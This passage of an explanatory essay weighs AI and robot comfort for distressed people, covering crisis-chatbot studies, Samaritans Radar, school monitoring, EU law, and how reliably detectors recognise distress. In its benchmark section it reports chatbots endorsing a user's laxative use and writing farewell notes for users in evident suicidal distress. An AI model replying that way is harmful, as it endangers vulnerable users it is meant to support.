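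In the fourth study, 148 people wrote about situations from their own lives and received replies. The AI outscored humans by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. People may have brought different kinds of problems to each source, which weakens the comparison. The human replies also came from strangers on a survey site, and a friend might have done better. Still, about a quarter of the participants chose AI most of the time.

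According to Nautilus, 40 per cent of participants in an experiment by the empathy researcher Anat Perry were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply rather than get a chatbot's at once. The other 60 per cent preferred the chatbot. Both critics and supporters of AI companions can cite this result, but the majority's preference seems more relevant to someone who is upset now.

All of these experiments measure what people think of a few paragraphs. They can't show whether someone in serious distress calms down or is less lonely a month later. That would require a trial that follows people over time.

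### Better than nothing

Calling AI comfort "better than nothing" means comparing it with having no company, but Bloom worries about people who could have had company. *In the News* (Pereira, 2025), a University of Toronto summary of his New Yorker essay, quotes his description of loneliness as "a little like a toothache of the soul". Toothache gets people to the dentist, and loneliness can push someone to ring an old friend or apologise to a brother. A person whose loneliness has been relieved by a chatbot may do neither. Bloom also thinks people improve by dealing with others who disagree with them and won't listen to every story. He worries that flattering, endlessly available chatbots could do real psychological damage, especially to the young.

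This is consistent with his hopes for the 80-year-old. Loneliness is useful only to someone who can do something about it, and a person with dementia whom nobody visits mostly can't. But the same chatbot is available to a 19-year-old who is nervous about going to a party.

Makers of AI companions reply that their products can help people reconnect with each other. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, has said that an AI companion should "help you connect with other people in your life", and that the happiness it brings can spread to the rest of a user's life. This is plausible for someone who feels too low to answer the phone. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 study in which companions relieved loneliness. It also cites the education researcher Julia Freeland Fisher, who objects that the study covered only short-term effects and that longer use could isolate people further. Users' mood during a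 chat can't settle Kuyda's claim, which is about what they do after they close the app. Some experts also believe that companies design these products mainly to keep people using them, which would give a company little reason to direct its users to other people.

Bloom wants to settle such disputes by comparing rates of harm. He says we should ask whether self-driving cars kill people less often than human drivers do, and whether people become suicidal or delusional more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, their mother or their best friend. He read the published extracts from Rottenberg's conversations and thought ChatGPT had said the sort of thing he would have wanted to say, but he didn't know whether it should have raised an alarm.

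Comparing rates is sensible, but it sets a harder test than whether a chatbot is better than nothing. A chatbot could easily help more than being alone but less than talking to one's mother, and Rottenberg's mother was in the house. The "better than nothing" defence fails when someone uses a chatbot in place of people who would have come. Supporters can still argue that Rottenberg would have told those people nothing. That may be true of some users, but it is very hard to establish for any one of them.

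The argument for AI that gives comfort has a different problem when no carer is present because of budget limits. In *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, older people and family carers feared that robots would replace human care. One family carer called the robot great technology but thought it would be "a bit sad" if it had to replace someone close. University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* attributes AI's good scores to health systems that leave doctors too little room to be human. It recommends less paperwork and adequate consultation time.

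Suppose a care home buys thirty companion robots and then cuts one of its two night posts. On any given night, a resident who would otherwise lie awake alone is probably better off with a robot. But she would be alone partly because the home bought the robots, so the manager can't defend the purchase by pointing to a staff shortage that the robots were used to justify.

Supporters reasonably reply that keeping robots out doesn't fill staff vacancies. If campaigners withhold comfort from residents to keep up the pressure for more staff, the residents go without it for the sake of a campaign that may fail. A home could partly answer the objection by committing to a minimum number of night staff before it buys any robots, so that families could check later whether it had kept its word.

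A woman may be crying at 3 a.m. while a nurse is on duty down the corridor who would come if she knew. In that case, the argument that a robot is "better than nothing" justifies having it talk to the woman until the nurse is free, but not leaving the nurse uninformed. To justify not telling the nurse, a supporter would have to rely on the argument from shame and show that the woman would rather the nurse didn't know.

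## The case for doing both, and the case against watching for distress

A robot could talk to the woman crying at 3 a.m. and also call the nurse. Supporters of comfort-then-connect designs think machines should respond to most distress roughly this way. They and two of the other camps take for granted that a machine may watch people for signs of distress, often without asking them. The fourth camp objects to this.

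### What people in a crisis did next

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, make a detailed case for comfort-then-connect. Through the charity Mental Health America, they recruited 53 American adults who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis, and asked each to write about the most memorable time they had done this. They also interviewed 16 experts (six clinicians and ten advocates). The researchers defined a crisis broadly, as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning. Only four respondents said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the AI. In 40 per cent of cases, the trigger involved someone close to the respondent, as when a parent died or a partner had an affair.

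Most respondents had tried turning to friends or family in a crisis before. But a third said they chose AI because they feared that people would judge them, 26 per cent didn't want to burden anyone, and 32 per cent said no professional or friend was available at the time. Some of this last group had a regular therapist who wasn't available at night. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend who was himself the problem, and an escalation-first system that alerted the closest person would have alerted him.

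After talking to the AI, 60 per cent took what the researchers call a positive action, but only 38 per cent turned to another person. Of all users, 20 per cent sought professional care and 18 per cent talked to a friend or relative. The 60 per cent also includes the 22 per cent who tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, such as a breathing exercise. A further 16 per cent went to sleep, which the researchers count as a lesser success because it suggests that any immediate danger had eased.

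Nobody reported calling a helpline. One respondent went to bed after growing frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

The testimonies are good evidence of why people turn to AI in a crisis, but they can't show that the AI caused what people did next. The study had no comparison group, and some respondents might have rung their therapist in the morning anyway. Four in five were satisfied with the conversation, but people who had a bad experience with a chatbot may have been less willing to spend 45 minutes writing about it, and those who came to the worst harm couldn't respond.

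### Readiness for the next step

Ajmani and colleagues use the stages-of-change model to explain why the helpline numbers failed. Psychologists developed the model by studying how people give up habits such as smoking. In the full model, a person at first does not see a problem (precontemplation), then recognises it but is not ready to act (contemplation), then prepares to change, acts, and maintains the change. People can also move back to earlier stages.

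The researchers use only the three middle stages. Someone who tells a chatbot about a crisis already knows that they need help, so they are in the contemplation stage. One clinician added that people often contemplate suicide and getting help at the same time. Action means getting support from a human, such as a counsellor or a friend. Preparation covers whatever makes that easier, such as deciding whom to tell, rehearsing what to say or calming down enough to say it. On this view, a good response makes the person more ready to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one.

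Calling a helpline requires action from someone who is still deciding whether to seek help. The researchers propose a "bridge conversation" instead, in which the chatbot might ask whether the person has someone they could go to tomorrow, then help them work out how to begin. One advocate compared this with an online quiz she had designed for people putting off a test for sexually transmitted infections. They learned about testing as they answered the questions, and the result directed them to a clinic.

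In a bridge conversation, the AI would have discussed Sophie Rottenberg's refusal to tell anyone and asked what she thought would happen if she told her parents.

She might still have refused for months. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that bridging may not suit someone who needs immediate escalation, and they leave the question of when that is to further research. A comfort-then-connect system therefore still needs a rule for when to stop persuading and contact someone. The stages are also only an interpretation. The researchers adopted the model after noticing that it fitted their interviews, and they did not measure anyone's readiness before and after a conversation.

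### When comfort works too well

The obvious objection to doing both is that comfort from the AI may make people less likely to contact another person. Paul Bloom's comparison of loneliness with toothache supports this objection. The woman who is calm by twenty past three may no longer want to ring her sister, and by breakfast she may feel silly for having considered it. One expert, who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, said of human connection, "The fact that it's harder than turning to ChatGPT makes it more worthwhile." The expert also warned that people with this disorder often seek reassurance compulsively, so each comforting answer can strengthen the compulsion.

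Supporters can reply that distress often stops people from seeking help. Someone convinced she is a burden doesn't become more willing to phone a friend as she feels worse, and people in a crisis tend to overestimate how much of a burden they are. One respondent described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" from a desperate night to a call to a therapist the next morning.

This reply works well for a single bad night but less well when the bad nights keep coming. Another respondent regularly used Character.ai for comfort and for the motivation to get out of bed, but was too embarrassed to tell anyone.

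Ajmani and colleagues want systems to watch for signs of over-reliance, such as repeated disclosures of crisis or long avoidance of other people, and to respond by encouraging human contact. A system can only detect these patterns if it keeps some record of earlier conversations. But they also want companies to keep as little crisis data as possible and let users delete it, since a leak could lead to someone losing their job. A company could perhaps store a count of crises without their content, but an employer who saw the count would still learn a good deal.

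### Samaritans Radar

Some people object to this kind of watching unless the person being watched has clearly agreed to it. One of their best examples is a British charity's short-lived app.

Samaritans, a helpline charity, launched Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, the charity knew of people who had posted about suicide on Twitter, received no response and then killed themselves. Radar was meant to give friends a second chance to notice such tweets. An algorithm searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". If it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

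Radar searched people's tweets without their agreement, and Samaritans did not notify them. To opt out, they had to find out about the app and contact the charity. By 2 November, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014), 3,000 people had activated Radar and it was tracking 1.64 million accounts, or nearly 550 per user.

The tweets were public and subscribers could already see them, as Samaritans argued, but people rely on others not noticing everything that is visible. Responsible Data points out that someone with a few followers who tweets while most of them are asleep can reasonably expect hardly anyone to read it. Radar removed that protection when the person was at their lowest. It also didn't check who was subscribing, and a petition quoted in BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* warned that "stalkers and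 bullies" could use the alerts to choose when to target someone.

Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. It closed Radar permanently the following March and deleted the data.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to the charity that December. A blogger obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and published it in *ICO: Samaritans Radar failed to comply with Data Protection Act* (2015). The regulator concluded that Radar was unlikely to have complied with the law. Organisations have to treat people fairly even when they use public information, and people would not expect a phrase in a tweet to trigger an email from a suicide-prevention charity about their state of mind. Some tweets would also have revealed something about a person's health, which the law protected more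 strictly. The regulator cited media figures suggesting that only 4 per cent of alerts were genuine, and doubted whether such a system could be fair. Most of the app's testers were connected with the project, and many were keen for it to succeed.

The letter also records that nobody had complained of actual damage. Nine days was too short a time to show much harm, or to show whether an alert had ever led a friend to help.

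### Hiding, and the cost of being noticed

Monitoring can also defeat its purpose if it makes people hide their distress, because an algorithm can only find distress that they put into words. A former Samaritans volunteer asked how likely anyone would be to tweet about their mental health if some of their followers received an alert each time. Many people used Twitter to talk to others with similar problems, and the charity later acknowledged the concern that Radar would lead them to censor themselves. The older people Berridge interviewed, and perhaps Rottenberg, hid things for similar reasons.

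There is little evidence on how many people would hold back. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) cites an Australian survey of the general public and users of the crisis service Lifeline, in which about half said they would be less likely to use such a service if they knew it relied on automated technology. But the question was about automation in general, and people don't always do what they tell a survey. Neville also describes how Crisis Text Line, an American service, shared anonymised conversation data with a company it had spun off to make customer-service software. It ended the arrangement in 2022 after a public outcry. People who texted in a crisis had technically accepted the terms, but few of them would have been in a state to read them, so their acceptance fell short of the clear consent that critics want.

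The third argument against monitoring is that the response to an alert can do more harm than the distress. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where thousands of school districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a school chat, and the monitoring software Gaggle flagged it. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother said officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the incident as "a teachable moment".

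That case concerned a supposed threat to others, but the same software looks for signs of suicide and self-harm. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows compulsory psychiatric examination. Some of those children may have been in great danger, and the figures don't show how many. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging.

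The most detailed false-alarm figures come from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues. Homework accounted for more than 200 of the false alarms. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

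Even so, officials in Lawrence found some cause for concern in roughly 400 alerts, and said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A false alarm rate of two in three may be tolerable if each false alarm leads to a five-minute talk with a kind teacher, but it is much harder to defend if it leads to a visit from the police. The same detector can therefore be acceptable in one school and harmful in another, depending on who receives the alert and what they do about it.

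The benefits are also hard to check. EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that Gaggle claimed to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, based on its own measures. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, reports the Associated Press's finding that no independent research had confirmed that such products work. The institute also cites cases in which monitoring revealed details of pupils' sexuality. Even an accurate alert could harm a pupil whose parents would throw him out for being gay.

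Students in Lawrence sued the school district in 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance. By that October the district had replaced Gaggle with another monitoring product without a board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). A federal judge later ordered the district to pay the students about $113,000 in legal fees because it had broken the state's open records law when they requested information, the newspaper reported in *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. The ruling did not settle whether the monitoring was lawful.

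### Confidant and informant

With Radar and Gaggle, people often didn't realise that anyone was watching. A companion robot raises a different problem, since its owner knows it is there and may tell it things because she trusts it. Jenkins and Draper argue that how much a robot should report depends on what it is for. A robot that is an extension of the healthcare team may properly tell the team when a patient ignores advice, but a companion that reports may lose its owner's trust.

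They asked their focus groups about Marie, a fictional 78-year-old with ulcers who dislikes her robot's reminders to raise her leg. She isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves around, and the robot could tell the nurse the true amount. If it does, it informs on someone who may have trusted it to keep her secrets. If it keeps quiet, it fails as part of the care team and the nurse treats her based on false information. A friend who was also her nurse would face the same conflict. The conflict would be worse with loneliness or despair, because Marie's nurse could measure an ulcer but might learn of despair only from what Marie had told the robot.

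The older people in the study were more willing than the carers to let a robot report to professionals, which surprised the researchers. One said there would be no point in having the robot otherwise. But others in the same groups called the idea unethical or "Big Brotherish".

Jenkins and Draper give safety priority over companionship. They expected physical care to bring greater benefits, and in 2015 they considered the evidence for companion robots weak. To limit the damage to trust, they want everyone involved to agree in advance on what the robot will report and to whom, and they suggest that the older person could revisit the decision from time to time. One professional carer proposed that patient and nurse look at the robot's records together, so that the patient would feel less as if the robot were telling on her.

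Advance agreement seems the best available answer to critics of monitoring. A person who chooses her sister to receive alerts while she is well has consented, and knows what will happen if she tells the robot that she wants to die, though she may still decide not to tell it. Advance agreement also does little for someone whose dementia is too advanced for her to understand the terms, and people at risk may refuse to name anyone. If consent is required, some of these people will go unnoticed. Letting owners choose the settings is also risky, because a domineering relative could change them.

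### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act gives legal force to part of the objection to monitoring. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, published that month, these exceptions are narrow, and an employer may not use the medical one to monitor staff for burnout or general stress. The guidelines also limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. Software that only searches a pupil's messages for worrying words would probably fall outside the ban.

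Elsewhere the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. A separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them was also due to start in August 2026. The Act does not require a chatbot's provider to alert anyone when a user is in danger, whereas China requires some providers to contact a guardian.

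The ban applies to people at work, so in a care home it protects the nurse more than the resident. The home may use a sensor to detect a resident's distress, but it may not use one to judge from a nurse's voice whether she is losing patience, unless it has a medical or safety reason. A sensor that only registers an unusual noise may not count as emotion recognition, because the Act distinguishes between detecting an obvious expression, such as a raised voice, and inferring the emotion behind it.

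## How reliably machines recognise distress

Most designs have to identify an emotion at least roughly, though a simple sensor may only register an unusual noise. A companion robot can't comfort its owner unless it detects that she is upset, and if a chatbot recommends a crisis line to everyone who has had a bad day, its users will soon ignore the advice. Researchers have built detectors that infer emotion from faces, voices, bodies, movement around the home and text. Their error rates vary widely, and the same detector can be useful on a dementia ward but nearly useless across a million chatbot users.

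### Measurements and labels

All detectors measure distress indirectly, through signals that tend to change when people are distressed. A machine-learning model learns which patterns in those signals go with examples that people have labelled as sad, agitated or suicidal.

| Signal | What the system measures | Where the label usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Movements of facial muscles, such as a lowered brow | Observers who rate the expression, or the emotion an actor meant to show |
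| Voice | Pitch, loudness, rhythm and other features of speech | Listeners who rate how excited or how negative the speaker sounds |
| Wearables | Limb movement, pulse, skin temperature and how well the skin conducts electricity | Staff notes and checklists |
| Behaviour at home | Movement between rooms, sleep, use of doors and appliances | A carer's report or the medical record |
| Text | Words, and sometimes earlier messages | Clinicians or other readers who judge what the writer meant |

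All these labels are judgements, usually made by someone other than the person who has the feeling. In *Utilizing a Wristband Sensor to Measure the Stress Level for People with Dementia*, Kikhia, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2016) note that clinical staff often measure stress in people with dementia by filling in a checklist. A wristband system trained on such checklists learns to predict what the staff would tick.

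In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for activation (from calm to excited) and valence (from negative to positive). They then compared the models' output with other speakers' ratings of their own feelings, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For 273 unscripted monologues, one speech model's activation scores agreed fairly well with listeners' ratings (0.48) but hardly at all with the speakers' own (0.03). Most of the models agreed better with the speakers on valence, at around 0.3. Listeners' ratings also agreed moderately with the speakers' on valence and not at all on activation, so a model trained on listeners' ratings could hardly have done well on activation.

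When the speaker was talking about something of great personal significance, the best model's agreement on valence rose to 0.8 in the monologues and 0.7 in a set of acted conversations. This is encouraging, because people in distress are usually talking about something that matters to them. But the researchers used a language model to decide which recordings were personally significant. They also left activation, which would help to distinguish panic from quiet despair, out of this analysis because the models predicted it so badly.

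Written messages cause similar disagreements. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares the emotions people reported during customer-service conversations with the labels three outside annotators gave the same messages. Agreement averaged 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

People's own reports can mislead too. Sophie Rottenberg told her parents that her suicidal crisis was temporary, and a detector trained to predict what she told them would have raised no alarm.

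### Faces

Emotions do not each have their own facial expression, though companies that sell software for reading faces have often assumed that they do. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary widely between cultures, between people and even within one person, and the same movement can accompany several emotions or none. Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry. A detector that relied on scowls would miss roughly three quarters of anger and would also flag people who were only concentrating.

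Sadness may be no easier to recognise. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analyses photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability. A resident with dementia isn't trying to show her feelings to anyone, so her face would give a camera in her room less information than an actor's would.

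Other researchers are more optimistic about faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* uses 45,231 videos of people's reactions, recorded in North America, Europe and Japan, to identify 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. By contrast, *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence that people in a small-scale society in northern Tanzania read emotion in faces as others do. The findings are compatible because thousands of videos can reveal a clear average pattern even though any one face at any one moment is ambiguous. That ambiguity matters for alerts, which depend on one face at one moment.

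Newer AI models can combine the face with the voice, the body and the surroundings. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 2,000 video segments, in most of which the researchers had degraded or removed the face, the sound or the whole picture. The models had to choose between six emotions and a neutral state. They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of each emotion that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, scored 46.6 per cent, and GPT-5.4-nano scored 26.2 per cent. Random guessing would get about one in seven right, so the models did better than chance, but they were not reliable enough to justify waking a relative.

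Most of these were small, cheap models, and a larger one might do considerably better. But the conditions were realistic for a bedroom at 3 a.m., where a camera gets a poor view of the face. When facial detail was already degraded, removing the audio cut Gemini's score from 49.8 to 37.3 per cent.

### People who cannot say what they feel

Dementia makes recognition more useful but harder to check. A person's own account of pain is often unreliable in advanced dementia, as *Faces of Pain in Dementia* explains, so clinicians have to rely on observation. Untreated pain is a common cause of distress and agitation, and staff who don't know the person can easily miss it.

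The most widely used automated tool for recognising distress is PainChek, an app for phones and tablets. A carer points the camera at the person's face for three seconds, and the software looks for nine muscle movements associated with pain. The carer then works through a checklist of 33 other signs, such as moaning or guarding part of the body. Each movement or sign counts for one point, and a total of seven or more indicates pain. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* analyses 2.1 million of these assessments, covering 89,230 nursing-home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The AI supplies at most nine of the 42 points. Because a carer has to be with the person to use it, PainChek can help the carer work out what is wrong but can't alert one who is elsewhere.

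Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested the PainChek app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. Most patients could not be asked directly about their pain, so the researchers compared the app with PAINAD, a scale on which an observer rates breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled. The two sets of scores correlated strongly (0.79) after patients had moved, for example from bed to chair, but less strongly (0.53) at rest. PainChek's result at rest was "no pain" in 86 per cent of assessments, whereas PAINAD indicated pain in 40 per cent of patients.

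Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable, and the correlations suggest that it ranks patients in roughly the right order. But treatment depends on whether the score crosses the threshold. PAINAD has a low threshold and may indicate pain too readily, but a second observer scale, the Abbey Pain Scale, also put the share of patients in pain at rest at about 43 per cent. This makes it more likely that PainChek was missing some of them. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents with advanced dementia* reports that PainChek's thresholds came from earlier comparisons with the Abbey scale. All of these comparisons test one way of observing people against another.

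Agitation is easier to see than pain because it includes pacing, shouting and resisting care, but the studies are small. *Wrist accelerometry for monitoring dementia agitation behaviour in clinical settings* (Cheung, So and colleagues, 2022) found only nine articles on using wrist movement to assess agitation. Au-Yeung, Miller and colleagues (2021) studied nocturnal agitation in a single 64-year-old man, whose medical record showed 17 agitated nights out of 96. They found that motion sensors in his rooms improved detection compared with a wristband.

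*Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* (Malioukis, Snead and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of wearables and other sensors. One of the better results came from a study that recorded movement, pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance in 20 patients at a specialised dementia unit in Toronto. The models reached a median AUC of 0.87, which means that a model would score a randomly chosen agitated period higher than a randomly chosen calm one 87 per cent of the time. The AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a nurse would get in a night, which depends on where the home sets the threshold and how much of the night is calm.

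Another Toronto study in the review, of 17 people over 600 days, found that models fitted to one patient outperformed models fitted to everyone. This is plausible, since pacing may be a sign of fear in one resident and an evening habit in another. But a personal model needs data on the resident's past behaviour, which is missing for new arrivals, who may well be the most upset people in the building.

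*An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* (Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger sample of 63 people with dementia living at home. The data came from motion sensors, a sleep mat, and light and temperature readings. Research staff asked carers and participants about agitation every week, which gave 242 agitated weeks and 270 calm ones. The model had a sensitivity of 71 per cent and a specificity of 75 per cent, so it missed 29 per cent of the agitated weeks and wrongly flagged a quarter of the calm ones. Specificity rose to 90 per cent when the researchers sorted the model's output into traffic-light categories by confidence.

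The tool classified whole weeks, so a community nurse could use it to decide which patients to ring on Monday, but it couldn't alert a carer while someone was agitated. The same group had earlier tried to predict agitation over six-hour windows but got too many false alarms. The weekly analysis also left out weeks when nobody could report on the person's behaviour, which may have been harder to classify.

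Published error rates are even scarcer for sound monitoring at night. Malioukis and colleagues describe DAVE, a 2017 system that analysed both the sound and the words of older people with dementia. It detected requests for help with 93 per cent accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide for rare events, because if only 1 per cent of recordings contained a call for help, a system that never raised an alert would be 99 per cent accurate. In another study in the review, for example, a model forecast agitation from room conditions with 98.6 per cent accuracy but missed about 15 per cent of episodes.

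The Dorset trial showed that care homes were willing to reduce their night rounds once they had sound sensors, but that doesn't establish how many distressed residents the sensors missed. To count them, someone would have to listen through entire nights, including those without alerts.

### Signs of suicide risk in text

A language model has an advantage over a bedroom sensor because it can ask questions. It also has more information, because people often tell chatbots what is wrong. The models do well when people say it outright. Even in August 2025, the leading chatbots generally responded well to questions at either extreme of suicide risk, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025).

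In May 2026 the Seattle company mpathic published results from mPACT, which tests models in longer conversations. Clinicians play users at varying levels of risk, and trained clinicians score the replies. For the suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies. GeekWire reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious risk but was weaker on subtle early signs. All six models did worse on eating disorders, where people often describe dangerous behaviour as dieting or discipline. When one user mentioned adding a laxative to a protein smoothie, the model called it a "smart mom move".

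AI laboratories pay mpathic to improve their models, as the company discloses in its announcement *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026). It therefore has reasons both to please its clients and to find problems it can sell them help with. It says it applies the same standards to clients and non-clients. Its scores combine detection, interpretation and response quality, so they can't be converted into a rate of missed cases.

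In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, reached similar conclusions after simulating more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with suicide-related fiction or farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the text. These would have counted as successes if replies had been judged only by whether they contained a helpline number.

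Distress is also harder to recognise when people express it indirectly or through local slang. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 10,003 such messages, most of them from Singaporean sources. "Barcode", for example, can refer to scars from self-harm. Three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled 30 messages for intent, purpose and the right response. Within each group, any two people's labels overlapped by only about half, so no detector could match all of them.

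Tan and colleagues then tested five systems, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When the reference answer called for emotional support, the systems provided it at least 90 per cent of the time. When it called for a clarifying question, the obvious way to resolve an ambiguous message, they asked one only 60 to 82 per cent of the time. These percentages are approximate because AI models scored the responses against reference answers that AI had also generated, after calibration to the six practitioners. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, both generated reference answers and scored responses.

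Looking at more than one message helps machines recognise distress. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect warning signs that emerge over time. For social media, *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) reports that detection improved by an average of 10 per cent when a model considered other people's interactions with a user as well as the user's own posts. Using those interactions means analysing the behaviour of more people without their consent, which was much of the objection to Samaritans Radar.

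### Why most alerts can be wrong

How much to trust an alert depends on both the detector and how common distress is among the people it monitors. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.15 per cent of a million chatbot users, or 1,500 people, are at risk of suicide. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent flags 1,350 of them. If its specificity is 99 per cent, it also flags 1 per cent of the 998,500 who are not at risk, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts are then correct, a positive predictive value of about 12 per cent.

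The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same detector is used in a group where 20 per cent of people are distressed, it produces 180 correct alerts and 8 false ones for every thousand people. About 96 per cent of its alerts are then correct.

The 0.15 per cent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that this share of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that the share amounted to about 1.2 million people. At that scale, the detector in the example would produce about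 8 million false alerts a week and miss 120,000 of these people.

OpenAI's figure is a reasonable basis for the example, but it isn't a count of people at risk. It leaves out users who only hint at suicide and may include some who were not in danger. It also depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and the post gives no error rates for them. A detector with 99 per cent specificity would have flagged more than 1 per cent of users, so OpenAI must have used something more specific or corrected for false alarms. The company acknowledges the general problem in a footnote comparing its task to screening for a rare disease. It also reports that clinicians judging the model's replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

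Raising specificity to 99.9 per cent would cut the false alerts in the example to about 1,000 per million users, and 57 per cent of all alerts would be correct. Alerts on individual messages would be less reliable, because OpenAI estimates that only 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With the original detector, about 4 per cent of those alerts would be correct.

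The 96 per cent figure is also too high, since no dementia study described above reports a detector that good. If a detector had the sensitivity and specificity that Bafaloukou and colleagues measured, and agitation occurred in 20 per cent of weeks, about 42 per cent of its alerts would be correct. In their data, where agitation occurred in nearly half the weeks, about 72 per cent would be correct.

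As with the school alerts in Lawrence, whether 42 per cent is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. In a care home, it might mean that a nurse looks in on a sleeping resident slightly more often than on a distressed one. That is tolerable for the residents, but the visits add to the nurse's workload. For a chatbot, even 12 per cent may be good enough if the chatbot only responds by gently asking how the user is.

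The evidence supports using tools that recognise distress to help staff with patients already in their care, by assessing pain at the bedside or picking out those who may have had a bad week. It also supports having a chatbot respond when a user says plainly that they are thinking of suicide. It doesn't support inferring despair from a face alone, or contacting someone's family automatically because of one ambiguous message.

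### The people it misses

No study compares every group, but machines seem most likely to miss people whose distress is quiet or indirect. PainChek is less reliable at recognising pain in residents who are lying still than in those who have just moved, and most residents lie still at night. In text, models are most likely to miss distress when people only hint at it, use slang the model doesn't know, or present an eating disorder as self-control.

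Detectors may also work less well for people who have nobody to report their distress, because researchers need someone to label when it occurs. In Bafaloukou and colleagues' study, 49 of the 127 people enrolled lived alone, but only 13 of the 63 whose data the researchers could use for the agitation model did. The model was therefore trained mainly on data from people who had a carer at home to notice their agitation, although an automatic alert would be more useful to someone who didn't. The 63 were also mostly white (52 people).

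## What trials of companion robots in care homes found

A companion robot can get by with fairly poor recognition of emotion, provided that people feel better for having it, because a robot that chirps at the wrong moment does little harm. A sensor that mistakes a restless night for misery, by contrast, sends a nurse on an unnecessary visit. To test whether people do feel better with a companion robot, researchers have run randomised trials, which use chance to decide who gets a robot so that the groups should be similar at the start. The best-known trials used Paro, a robotic seal that weighs about as much as a newborn baby, responds to touch and sound, moves its tail and flippers, and cries like a seal pup.

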